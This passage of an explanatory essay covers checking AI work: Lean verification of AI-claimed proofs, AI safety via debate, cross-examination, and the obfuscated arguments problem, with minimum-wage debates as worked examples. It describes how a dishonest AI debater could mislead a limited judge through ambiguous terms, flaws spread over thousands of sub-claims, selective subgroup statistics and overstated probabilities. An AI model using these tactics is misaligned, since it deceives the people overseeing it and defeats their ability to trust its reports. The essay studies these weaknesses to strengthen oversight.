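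That reading still matters, because the kernel can't check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Four days after the October release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer wrote in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. They also reported that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 percent of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27 percent. The kernel accepts a correct proof of either kind, so someone who knows the original problem has to check whether the code states the full problem or a special case.

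A committee of five physicists did this kind of reading in November, after OpenAI announced that a model had solved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem. The problem, which concerns whether the equations behind much of particle physics have a firm mathematical basis, is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reported that the written proof was 1,147 pages long and the Lean code about a million lines. The committee accepted the result after checking that the formalisation corresponded to the problem, though its members did not claim to fully understand the written proof. This is one of the closest cases to a weak verifier checking a stronger prover. OpenAI had convened the committee, but the committee published the Lean code, so others could repeat the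 check.

The Lean code may prove the right theorem by a different argument from the one in the accompanying paper. In September OpenAI had announced a solution to another of the million-dollar problems, which asks whether the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. Mint reported that the model took about 88 hours to find its solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the paper with the code and found that the two did not match. For instance, one estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean theorem requires five and reaches its result by a different calculation. They took no position on whether the written proof was correct. Hansen thought the Lean code did solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times'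 *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI answered that its models might have found two distinct proofs.

Bastounis and colleagues also gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a true statement about a cubic polynomial, with a proof that factorised it wrongly, and asked for a Lean version of that proof. The model returned a correct Lean proof with the right factors. Anyone who saw only that the code passed might have concluded that the original argument was sound. The researchers also proved that no general method can translate ambiguous mathematical prose faithfully in every case, and that the task is even harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. This result concerns the worst case, and many ordinary proofs may still be easy to translate. But a legislature would face the same problem, since its members act on written reasons. A report might attribute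 the job losses to automation when the verified model derived them from slower hiring.

Verification has advanced quickly since October. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's model Claude. According to Hindustan Times, he released about 17 million lines of Lean code and no conventional proof. The next day the non-profit that develops Lean said it had run the code through the checker and had "full confidence" in the result. The hypothesis takes only a line or two to state, though anyone is unlikely to read the whole proof.

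AI systems have also started to formalise mathematics that people had already accepted. The company Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof fills tens of thousands of pages. Quanta Magazine reported that in doing so the company found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. But when researchers at Meta claimed in May to have formalised 26 textbooks, their work was full of errors.

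Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, is less comfortable accepting results this way. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he wrote that he believes claims verified in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority because he doesn't know they are true until he has studied them himself. Most people who rely on Lean have never inspected its kernel, but they don't have to trust the AI system that wrote the proof, and anyone with the code can rerun the check. For an auditor, this is much better than trusting the record of a prover that may be dishonest.

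### An exact claim about a fixed input

Jake Taylor, who helped set up the US government's AI safety institute and now runs an AI company, thinks that mathematics is ahead of other fields in this respect. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, observes that anyone can download the August proofs and verify them in minutes, while checking lags behind in engineering, biotechnology and defence. Some of the difference comes from a lack of investment in tools, which is what he wants governments to fix. But the methods themselves also have a precondition. Sum-check, refereed delegation and Lean all need an exactly stated claim about a fixed input, and proofs about data need a fixed population that the verifier can sample. Every layer of the minimum-wage analysis contains some claims of this kind, but below the top layer they are not quite the claims that a legislator cares about:

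| Layer | A claim that these methods can check | What a legislator wants to know |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | This program, run on these data, gives 1.3 million lost jobs | The same |
| Data | These wage figures match a random sample of payroll records | Whether the figures match what people earn |
| Causal estimates | This formula, applied to these 11 studies, gives −0.25 | How strongly employers respond to a forced raise |
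| Ten-year prediction | This model's figure for its final year follows from its assumptions | How many people will be jobless in that year |
| Weighing gains and losses | With these weights, the gains exceed the losses | Whether the weights are right |

The computation layer fully meets the precondition, and the data layer meets it where trustworthy records exist. For causal estimates, a proof checker could also confirm a conditional claim, for example that a method recovers the true effect of raising the minimum wage if the places that raised it would otherwise have changed in the same way as the places that did not. But economists' disagreements are mostly about whether such conditions hold, and the proof would not settle that.

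Some researchers are extending interactive proofs to computations that consult an outside source of answers, which could include a person's judgements. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent protocol of this sort by Chen and colleagues. One version works if corrupting a small share of the answers would not change the result. But both sides still have to fix the entire computation in advance. That is hard in social science, where, as Li and colleagues point out, a project involves many choices with several plausible options and some unwritten requirements. One such requirement is that an analyst should not calculate hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then report the most surprising one. An AI system that did this could still give a flawless proof of the number it reported.

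Exact statements can also be very long. The Yang–Mills committee could compare the formal statement with a problem that mathematicians had spent decades making precise. But a formal statement of the minimum-wage simulation would have to include every rule for how households behave and all of the thousands of elasticities. The auditors would not need to check the arithmetic, but they would have to read most of the model to know what had been proved.

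## Debate between two AI systems before a limited judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method that could work for claims too inexact for a proof checker. Two AI systems argue against each other until they have narrowed their disagreement to one small point, which a person then settles. Unlike in refereed delegation, that point can be any question a person can answer.

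### The rules

The two debaters, usually called Alice and Bob, see the same question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge picks a winner. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to choose the one who "said the most useful true thing". Alice and Bob choose their own answers, so they may give the same one, but only one of them can win.

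"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the method with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. The judge leans toward Bali because it sounds warmer, but Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind, which may be long after the judge first feels sure. If Alice had switched her answer to Hawaii halfway through, she would have lost, because Bali was already a sufficient reply to Alaska.

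A full comparison of the two places would cover beaches, prices, weather and much else, along with every reply to every point, but the judge hears only one line of argument. If both debaters are strong, each steers that line towards the opponent's weakest point, so its outcome is evidence about the whole comparison. Similarly, an amateur who watches two professionals play one game of Go can count the score and conclude that the winner is probably the better player, without understanding the moves.

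Debate only works if, as "AI Safety via Debate" puts it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper treats that as an empirical question whose answer may differ between settings. It also presents debate as a way to train AI systems. Two copies of a system would debate many questions, learn that honesty wins, and afterwards answer questions without debating. An audit office could instead hold a debate about one particular analysis, with its own staff as judges.

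### What taking turns adds

Suppose the judge can do only a modest amount of calculation, within the kind of limit that defines P and NP. What the judge can find out then depends on who is allowed to speak:

| Who speaks | The answer is "yes" if | Class of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | The judge can work it out alone | P |
| Alice, once | Alice has a statement that the judge accepts | NP |
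| Alice, then Bob | Alice has a statement that the judge still accepts after every possible reply | Σ₂P, which contains NP |
| Both, for many turns | Alice has a statement such that, for every reply, she has a further statement, and so on, until the judge accepts | PSPACE |

When Alice answers unopposed, the judge can settle questions in NP, because her statement is a certificate the judge can check. On her own, she can show that Alaska is a good destination. To show that nowhere is better, she would have to rule out every alternative, but a strong opponent who fails to name a better place does that for her.

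Debate can settle any problem in PSPACE by repeated halving, as refereed delegation does. A computation with 60 bits of memory can run for about a quintillion steps before it has to repeat itself. One debater states the contents of the memory at the midpoint, the other picks the half he thinks contains an error, and they repeat this on that half. After 60 rounds, a single step remains for the judge to check, and the judge has read only about 60 short descriptions of the memory.

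Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers below some very large number. Alice gives the total and the count for each half of the range, Bob says which half is wrong, and they repeat this within that half until they disagree about one number. The judge has to do some addition and test whether that number is prime. No known method could finish the count for a range hundreds of digits long, so neither debater could play this game in practice. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, so Irving and colleagues call it an analogy.

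A single prover facing random questions can also establish anything in PSPACE, as Shamir proved, so debate is no more powerful by this measure. But debate works better with human judgement. Sum-check needs a polynomial, and nobody has a formula for what a person will find convincing. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) notes that IP = PSPACE no longer holds in general when the computation consults a black box, such as a person who gives answers but whose reasoning nobody can write down. Halving still works, because the judge can ask that person the last question.

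The theorem also assumes that the judge answers the last question correctly, but that question can be small and still unfamiliar. For example, Alice claims that a mathematical proof thousands of pages long first goes wrong at a certain lemma. Bob defends the lemma, and they narrow the dispute to a single inference: this functor is a left adjoint of that one, no functor has two left adjoints, so this is the only one. A judge who has never heard of functors can see that the conclusion follows, and Alice cannot switch to disputing another line because she had to name the first error. Irving and colleagues expected this example to leave readers uneasy and thought only experiments could show whether people judge such debates well.

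The debaters also need to be about equally strong. If one debater were much more capable than the other, it could tell lies that the other could not refute, which is one reason to use two copies of the same system. Equal strength isn't enough if both have limited computing power, because a dishonest debater can sometimes build an argument with a flaw that neither side can find.

### Cross-examination

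Irving and colleagues tested a simple version of debate on images of handwritten digits. One program argued for the correct digit and a second program argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels, six in all, to a judge, which was an image classifier that could see only those pixels. With six random pixels, the classifier was right 59.4 percent of the time. Debate raised this to 88.9 percent when the second program had to name its wrong digit in advance, and to 74.4 percent when it did not.

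When a debate is in ordinary language, a dishonest debater can avoid committing itself by using ambiguous terms. In a debate about the minimum wage, Alice might use "affected workers" to mean everyone who earns less than 15 dollars an hour when she counts them, but only those on the old minimum when she calculates their average raise. Cross-examination, a later addition to debate, makes this harder. Bob can ask a separate copy of Alice, which has not seen the latest exchange, what the phrase means. If the copy's answer differs from Alice's, the judge sees the contradiction. If it matches, Alice has to defend both numbers under the same meaning.

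When the dispute is about a computation, cross-examination can replace the repeated halving with one challenge. Alice writes out every step in advance, Bob points to a step that does not follow from the earlier ones, and the judge checks only that step. Bob has no such step to point to if Alice's result is true and she wrote the steps honestly, but there must be at least one if her result is false.

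### Forty-three bits

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes the computation being debated as a circuit, a network of gates that each turn two bits into one. An AND gate, for instance, outputs 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The paper proves that a judge can decide a debate about a circuit of s gates by reading at most log2(s) + 3 bits. Bob's message is the address of one gate, which takes log2(s) bits. The other three bits are the values that Alice wrote down for that gate's two inputs and its output.

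For a circuit of a trillion gates, the address takes 40 bits, because 2^40 is about 1.1 trillion. The judge therefore reads 43 bits. If they show an AND gate with inputs 1 and 0 and an output of 1, Bob wins. A circuit a thousand times larger would add only ten bits.

The judge cannot read far fewer bits than this. If the result depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge in any debate protocol must read about 20 bits. A judge who picks bits at random and may be wrong a third of the time still needs about 17. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also apply cross-examination to the judge's own reasoning. In an ordinary debate, the judge might need a long calculation to decide who won, so Alice can write out that calculation too, and Bob can point to a mistake in it. As a result, for every problem in PSPACE, the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

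This count omits most of the work an audit would require. Alice has to write down a trillion bits, or 125 gigabytes, and Bob has to find a faulty one among them. The proof assumes both have unlimited computing power, and the paper lists weaker debaters as an open problem. The judge also has to know how the gates are connected, so the entire circuit must be agreed on beforehand.

The count also gives every bit equal weight, however hard it is to judge. Anyone can see that 1 AND 0 is not 1, but if a bit records whether a comparison between two states is fair, an economist could spend months on it and still get it wrong.

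### Debaters with limited computing power

In their 2024 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues partly addressed the problem of how much work the debaters must do. They model the person as a human-judgement oracle, which answers small questions correctly. An argument may require many such answers. One debater, Alice, writes out the whole argument and predicts the person's answer wherever a human judgement is needed. The other debater, Bob, points to one step he thinks is wrong. The judge checks that step, which requires asking a real person at most one question.

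The number of human judgements therefore stays the same however long the argument is. If an analysis depended on a million judgements of ten minutes each, one person would need about 80 working years to make them. A debate would need only ten minutes of that person's time. If solving the problem without a debate takes T steps, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps, which is only slightly more, and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. This is called doubly-efficient debate because both the honest debater and the judge can do their parts efficiently.

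In return, Alice has to write out the entire argument in steps that a person could check, and Bob has to be able to follow them all. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an explanation of the result by the paper's authors, considers the objection that an AI system's reasoning might not break down into such steps. If any computation can simulate any other with a moderate slowdown, as most computer scientists believe, the reasoning has some version that a person could check. But a "moderate" slowdown could square the number of steps, for example, turning a billion into a quintillion.

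An AI system might take a fraction of a second to estimate how restaurants respond to higher wages, using patterns it learned from a large share of everything written about restaurants. An argument for that estimate that a human could check might be about as long as the training data. Alice, defending the estimate, could give a short version and expand whichever step Bob disputes, but Bob may know that some step is wrong without knowing which, a difficulty known as the obfuscated arguments problem.

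### When people give different answers

It is not very realistic to model human judgement as an oracle that always gives the same correct answer, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues have a second protocol in which each answer comes from a randomly chosen person. In their example, Alice reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn and must exclude any with a clear flaw. She excludes one and predicts that three quarters of people would agree it is flawed. If Bob challenges this step, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

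This protocol also addresses a problem with simulations that involve chance. Irving and colleagues had noticed that Alice could choose the outcomes of random events to suit her. In a simulated labour market, she could have every worker who lost a job find another the next week. Each event would be plausible, but the overall result would be very unlikely. In the 2024 protocol, Alice states the probability of each event, and then she and Bob each supply a number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. If the result is no higher than the stated probability, the event happens. The result is random as long as one of them picks at random, without knowing the other's number.

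The proof needs one more assumption, a Lipschitz condition, which limits how much small changes in people's answers can affect the conclusion. Let M be the argument, O the real distribution of people's answers, and O′ any slightly different distribution. The condition is that, for some number K,

|P(M says yes, using O) − P(M says yes, using O′)| < K × (the largest difference between O and O′ on any one question).

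A simple average satisfies this with K at about 1. If every answer becomes 0.1 percentage points more likely to be "yes", the average share of yeses rises by 0.1 points. Whether the number of yeses is odd is much more sensitive to small changes. If 1,000 answers each have a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong, the average barely changes, but the odd-or-even result will be right only about 57 percent of the time. Policy recommendations can be sensitive too. Suppose a rule supports a higher minimum wage only if it would eliminate fewer than a million jobs. If the estimate is close to a million, a tiny change in the evidence could reverse the recommendation.

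The number of human judgements in this protocol depends on K but not on the length of the argument, and it is still very large. When Bob makes a challenge, the paper's formula gives about 20 million answers for K = 1 and about 2 billion for K = 10. The proof did not need to keep these numbers small, and the Lean version uses different constants. But the judge has to tell whether Alice's stated probability is off by a sixth of a percentage point, and even an ordinary opinion poll with that margin of error would need about 350,000 people. The protocol guarantees only that the honest side wins at least 60 percent of the time, so the judge would have to repeat the debate to be confident.

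### A debate about the minimum wage

Suppose Alice defends the claim that a 15-dollar minimum wage would cost 0.8 million adults their jobs. In a simple calculation, she multiplies CBO's 2019 figures: about 14 million affected adults, an average forced raise of 21 percent, and an elasticity of −0.27. Bob thinks 0.8 million is too high. He accepts the formula and the number of affected adults, so he has to dispute the raise or the elasticity.

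If Bob disputes the raise, the debate can end with a fact the judge can check. Bob says the average is 18 percent, three points from Alice's figure. Alice divides the affected adults in the survey into two equal groups, and both debaters state an average for each. Their figures for at least one group must differ by at least three points, and the debate continues there. The whole survey covered about 160,000 workers, so 18 divisions are enough to reach a single person. Alice says the law would force a 24 percent raise for this worker, and Bob says 12 percent. Both assume her pay would have grown by 3.5 percent a year until 2025, but Alice starts from a 2018 wage of 9.50 dollars an hour and Bob from 10.50. The judge checks the 2018 wage in the employer's payroll record.

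The record must come from the employer, not from either debater, because, as Irving and colleagues note, debate only works if the debaters cannot fake the evidence they reveal. The judge also has to understand how Alice divides the workers, or she could move people between groups as it suited her. Any mistake could lose Alice the debate. If 21 percent is nearly right but she has one worker's wage wrong, a dishonest Bob could steer the debate to that worker and win, even though the error barely changes the average.

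Suppose Bob instead disputes the elasticity and says that it is closer to −0.1. Alice relies partly on a study of two neighbouring counties in different states, only one of which raised its minimum wage. Bob accepts the study's employment figures but points out that a large warehouse opened in one of the counties in the same year. They now disagree only about whether employment in the two counties would have changed in the same way without the higher minimum wage. Alice says that it had done so for the previous ten years, and Bob says that the warehouse makes those years a poor guide. The judge can check every fact that either of them mentions, but no record shows how employment would have changed without the increase.

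The judge could ask a panel of economists, as in the protocol for uncertain judgements. If Alice predicted that 75 percent of them would accept the comparison, and about that many did, she would win the point even if the economists were wrong about the two counties.

Even if the judge could settle this, 10 of the 11 studies would remain. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarise all the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary. They say this works perfectly when the pieces combine by a simple operation such as addition, but they are not sure it works in general. Li and colleagues give an example with an equally simple rule, that a claim is true if most of the correct published papers support it. CBO chose its elasticity by judging which studies deserved more weight, not by a vote or an average, and Alice and Bob could disagree about those weights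 without disagreeing about any single study.

In this second debate, the honest answer might be that nobody knows the elasticity precisely enough to choose between −0.27 and −0.1. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can show that the admission is justified. Alice might show, for example, that several defensible ways of weighting the studies give very different results. If the judge is too easily satisfied, debaters will learn to plead ignorance about every hard question. An auditor would notice if they did so all the time, but would find it much harder to notice a debate in which both sides should have admitted ignorance and neither did.

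## Obfuscated arguments: a flaw that neither side can find

The two debaters, Alice and Bob, are copies of the same AI system, so if Alice knows where the flaw in her argument is, Bob knows too. This protects the judge against someone like Robert Moses, an unelected New York official who drafted state laws. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* recounts how he gave himself enormous power with a few key phrases that the legislators did not understand. Moses knew which phrases mattered, and an equally skilled lawyer on the other side could have pointed them out. The protection fails against an obfuscated argument, which supports a false conclusion and contains a flaw that neither debater can locate.

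### Physics questions before lay judges

Researchers at OpenAI ran into this problem while watching people debate. In 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues had people who knew physics debate in front of people who did not, as a stand-in for superhuman AI systems debating in front of humans (*Writeup*). They took their questions from the book *Thinking Physics*. One question was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

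At first the debaters exchanged statements of up to 350 characters. This did not work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on each debate. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, and steered the discussion away from the weak parts of their case. The team then imposed more structure. Each debater made an argument of two to four short claims, the opponent objected to some of them, and the next round dealt with only one of the disputed objections. By the last round, the judge had to decide only one narrow point.

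Dishonest debaters then took advantage of ambiguous words. One used "the iceberg" to mean either the ice and the air inside it or only the ice, depending on which claim the opponent attacked. The team responded with cross-examination. Since nobody can copy a human debater, they suggested questioning a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the ambiguous statement.

*Debate update*, a December 2020 report by Barnes and Christiano, describes two changes to the scoring. One made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the next point, because dishonest debaters could otherwise prolong the debate forever by choosing the same point again and again. A debater who was closing in on a real flaw would regain the lost points, but one with no flaw to find would keep losing more.

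The other change dealt with exaggerated probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98 percent chance of being true, and the honest debater says so while the dishonest one says 99.99 percent. If the judge rewards whoever was closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100. The team instead used a score based on the logarithm of the probability each debater gave to the actual outcome. Over 100 such claims, the dishonest debater gains about 2 points relative to the honest one on the 98 true claims and loses more than 10 on the two false ones.

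### The problem that remained

Barnes came across an obfuscated argument while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. She believed that without friction they had to squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but she could not find the mistake.

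If she had told the judge about the perpetual motion machine instead, the judge would have had to weigh two large arguments against each other. Barnes and colleagues wanted debates to end with one small claim that a layperson could settle.

Under their rules, an argument stood unless the opponent could show a flaw in it. According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), a dishonest debater can therefore use an obfuscated argument to force a draw. In a 2021 interview with AI safety podcast host Daniel Filan, Barnes said draws worried her as much as losses, because a method that always ends in a draw is useless.

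Barnes and Christiano reported that, as far as they could tell, they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. But Barnes told Filan that they had not shown this robustly. They had written and reviewed some of these arguments but had not systematically asked other experts to find the flaws. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in this work and that some debates may tend toward it. The experiments show that people can produce obfuscated arguments unintentionally, but they don't measure how often AI debaters would.

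### Factors that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes, to illustrate the problem. Finding those primes is extremely hard, but showing that the number is not prime is easy. If an odd number n is prime, then 2^(n−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. For n = 15, 2^14 is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 is not prime. The test doesn't reveal the factors 3 and 5, and a computer can run similar tests on 617-digit numbers in a fraction of a second.

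In a slightly tidied version of their example, Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. A number that is not prime always has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so she only has to rule out factors up to that point. She picks some number X in this range and makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor from 2 up to X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor between X and its square root.

Bob has run the test, so he knows that one of these claims is false, but he doesn't know which. If he could always tell, he could find the factor with about a thousand answers by asking the same question about smaller and smaller ranges. Since he can't, he has to guess. Alice then divides the half he chose in the same way, and he guesses again. If each guess has an even chance of being right, the chance that the factor is still in the range he has chosen after 20 rounds is less than one in a million.

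Alice could also divide the range into many intervals at once, as in the version in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, and Bob would then have to check every interval. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes the same point about obfuscated arguments in general, stating that the opponent can do no better than guess at random.

Alice can make the same complaint about Bob's argument. His test relies on a proof that such tests work, and she can say the proof contains a mistake without knowing where it is. Barnes and Christiano do not think this would fool a judge for long. The proof is fairly short, and finding a mistake in it would be much easier than factoring RSA-2048, so if Alice cannot find one, there probably isn't one. The two sides become much harder to tell apart when the honest argument is also too long to check.

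### A recipe for hiding a flaw

Barnes and Christiano give a general recipe for obfuscated arguments. Alice starts with the answer she has to defend, which may be false. She looks for a related sub-claim that is probably true if her answer is right and about as likely to be true as false if her answer is wrong. The sub-claim has to be substantial enough that, if it is false, assuming it would help her case. It should also sound like something an honest debater would say. She argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies her answer, then repeats the process.

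Suppose her answer is wrong and she has collected ten independent sub-claims this way. The chance that all ten are true is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. Otherwise, at least one is false, and on average five are. Valid reasoning from false premises can lead to a false conclusion, so she may not need to make any mistakes in her reasoning. She and Bob both know that some of the premises are probably false, but neither knows which.

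If the judge could settle any of the ten directly, Alice would soon be caught, since about half of them are false. So she defends each one with further sub-claims, and the false ones become rarer as the argument grows. Barnes and Christiano demonstrate this with formal logic. For example, suppose Alice wants to prove that 15 is prime, and there is a tossed coin under a cup that nobody has looked at. She makes two claims:

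1. The coin shows heads.
2. If the coin shows heads, then 15 is prime.

In formal logic, an "if" claim is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. The second claim is false if the coin shows heads, and the first is false if it shows tails. Exactly one of them is false, and nobody can tell which without lifting the cup. Alice can split each claim again in a similar way with another coin, which gives her four claims. Only one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten levels of splitting she has 1,024 claims, and after twenty she has more than a million, but still only one is false.

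The recipe requires relevant sub-claims because no judge would accept a coin flip as evidence about prime numbers. In physics or economics, a debater can find many relevant claims with about an even chance of being true.

### What the judge sees

If an argument has 10,000 steps, all of them necessary, and one is flawed, a judge who checks 100 steps at random has a 1 percent chance of finding the flaw. The judge would have to check 9,000 steps for a 90 percent chance. If the judge initially thought the argument was equally likely to be sound or to contain one such flaw, finding no flaw in 100 steps would raise the probability that it is sound from 50 percent to only about 50.3 percent.

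Listening to the debaters does not help much either. An honest opponent of a flawed argument has to say that there is a mistake somewhere but that any given step is probably fine, and a dishonest opponent can say the same about a sound argument. The steps the judge checks will all be correct in the sound argument and almost all correct in the flawed one.

The honest physics arguments were hard to judge as well. Barnes and Christiano show two that were less than half written out and already had about 30 sub-claims each. On the sub-claims at the ends of the branches, the debaters disagreed by at most a few percentage points, with one giving a probability of about 100 percent and the other 96. The judge often needed to be at least 99 percent confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

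### What debaters of limited power can establish

The PSPACE theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, which nobody expected real AI systems to have. The hope was that real systems could reason cleverly enough to find the flaw in an argument far too large to write out. Barnes and Christiano came to see this as overly optimistic. They concluded that if the debaters can solve only problems in P, the judge can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA.

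MA stands for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin, who has unlimited computing power, sends Arthur one written proof. Arthur checks it using a limited number of steps and some random choices. If the claim is true, some proof has at least a two-thirds chance of being accepted. If the claim is false, every proof has at most a one-third chance. Arthur can make errors much rarer by repeating the check. MA is therefore a version of NP that allows random checks, and most researchers believe it is much smaller than PSPACE.

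For a debate, this means that the whole argument has to be short enough for the debaters to write out and check. But Barnes and Christiano point out that if the debaters can do that, the judge hardly needs a complicated debate. Both sides could submit their complete arguments, and an AI model trained to imitate a human checker could read every step. People could then still verify arguments too long for them to read, provided the arguments are short compared with the amount of computing used to train the system. The doubly-efficient protocol of 2024 has this restriction. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call it a significant sacrifice, because the original idea was that debaters would expand only the parts in dispute.

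### Knowledge that experts cannot write down

Experts often know things that they cannot prove to a layperson. Barnes and Christiano think that on many questions an expert is right to be 90 percent confident but could not, in a reasonable amount of time, write an argument for that confidence that a layperson could check step by step. Experts have concepts that laypeople lack, so a short argument between experts can become very long in everyday terms. Experts may also trust those concepts because of experience rather than any argument.

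Barnes gave Filan the example of two debaters who disagree about how to approach a physics problem. One says it works better to think about energy and the other says it works better to add up the forces, each relying on problems they have solved before. A judge who has not solved those problems does not have a small claim to check.

AI systems also learn rules of thumb from their training data. In theory, Alice could defend one by stating how well it worked on each half of the data, and Bob could challenge whichever figure was wrong. But an AI system does not keep such records, so neither debater would know which figure that was, and Alice's defence would be another obfuscated argument.

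At the time, Barnes and Christiano were considering imitative generalisation as a different method for this kind of knowledge. The AI system would turn what it had learned into written instructions, and people would judge whether the instructions were reasonable. In Barnes's example, a system learns to recognise dog breeds from photos in which every husky is standing in snow. The instruction "if there is snow, it's a husky" fits all the photos, but anyone who knows about dogs would reject it. Barnes told Filan that they did not yet have a version that seemed likely to work in practice.

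### An argument that a higher minimum wage costs no jobs

Suppose a 15-dollar minimum wage would eliminate a million jobs, but Alice claims it would eliminate none. Both debaters know she is wrong, because they have learned from a vast amount of data how employers respond to higher costs.

Alice admits that restaurants would lay people off. But she argues that higher menu prices would lead customers to buy more ready-made meals, so supermarkets would hire cooks. Shelf-stackers would take those jobs, and laid-off waiters would replace the shelf-stackers. For every region and type of employer, she estimates an elasticity for each change in what customers buy and a rate for each move between jobs. Her argument has 10,000 sub-claims, which together imply that everyone who loses a job finds a new one. One sub-claim, that supermarkets need as many workers per meal as restaurants do, is badly wrong,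 because supermarkets would buy the meals from automated factories. Most of the displaced workers' new jobs depend on this sub-claim.

Bob is sure that so many people would not all find new jobs, but the false sub-claim looks no more doubtful to him than the others. The judge asks economists about 100 sub-claims picked at random, which gives only a 1 percent chance of including the false one. The economists find all 100 reasonable. Even if the judge had picked the false one, the economists might have let it pass, since there are no records of how supermarkets respond to a law that does not exist yet.

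Alice could also avoid any glaring error by dividing a lie into many small errors. Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a counting problem. The debaters can count short ranges of numbers exactly but can only roughly estimate the count for most long ones. They both know the true total for one long range, and Alice claims a total that is 1,000 too high. She divides the excess evenly between the two halves, so Bob has no reason to challenge one half over the other. After ten rounds of halving, the remaining piece has an excess of about one, and after twenty, there is only about a one-in-a-thousand chance that it contains any error.

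In the minimum-wage analysis, Alice could spread the missing million job losses over 1,000 groups of workers, making each group's estimate too low by 1,000 jobs. Bob might be sure about the national total but unable to estimate the losses in any one group to within 1,000 jobs.

### Telling obfuscated arguments from honest ones

Barnes and Christiano argue against having the judge distrust very long arguments, because honest arguments can be just as long. Their physics examples support this. An honest AI analysis of the minimum wage would also contain thousands of elasticities.

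Obfuscated arguments are also conjunctive: one false step among many can overturn the conclusion. Barnes and Christiano found that honest arguments can be fairly conjunctive too. How conjunctive they are may depend on the subject. In an honest estimate of total job losses, a small error in one of a thousand groups would barely change the total, whereas Alice's claim about supermarkets affects almost everything. Later protocols, including one that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, try to prevent obfuscation by requiring arguments that still hold despite small errors.

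A difference between the argument Alice gives the judge and how she reached her answer is another possible sign of dishonesty, but not a conclusive one, because an honest debater's argument may differ in the same way. An honest debater who reached the right answer through intuition has to justify the intuition or build a longer argument without it, and the longer argument will not match how she thought.

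The judge could also ask whether there is a shorter route to the answer. For RSA-2048 there is one, and Bob can show it to the judge. Barnes told Filan that in mechanics she might be suspicious of an argument about forces, because arguments about energy are usually simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like. A lay judge would be in the second position most of the time. Bob could start a second debate about whether Alice's argument is needlessly complicated. But his reason might be that he has solved many similar problems and knows her approach tends to get messy, which he also cannot easily prove to a layperson.

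Obfuscated arguments may be harder to build than these examples suggest. A reader of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* commented that they might be possible only in circumstances that a judge could learn to recognise, because the liar has to spread the error over many sub-claims. In some subjects, such a lie might soon contradict itself. The reply was that weaker versions are probably common. For example, Alice might give the best answer she found in a limited time, knowing that more work might turn up a better one. In most such cases, Bob can win if he has more time or computing power than Alice. An audit office could therefore give each side extra computing power in turn and see whether the answer changes. This would not help with RSA-2048, because Bob would learn almost nothing until he found the factor, and no practical amount of computing would find it.

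An auditor who rejected every long, conjunctive argument would never accept Alice's story about the supermarkets. This would preserve soundness but sacrifice completeness, because the auditor would also reject true conclusions whose only supporting arguments were long and conjunctive.

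## Arguments that survive small errors, and protocols that require them

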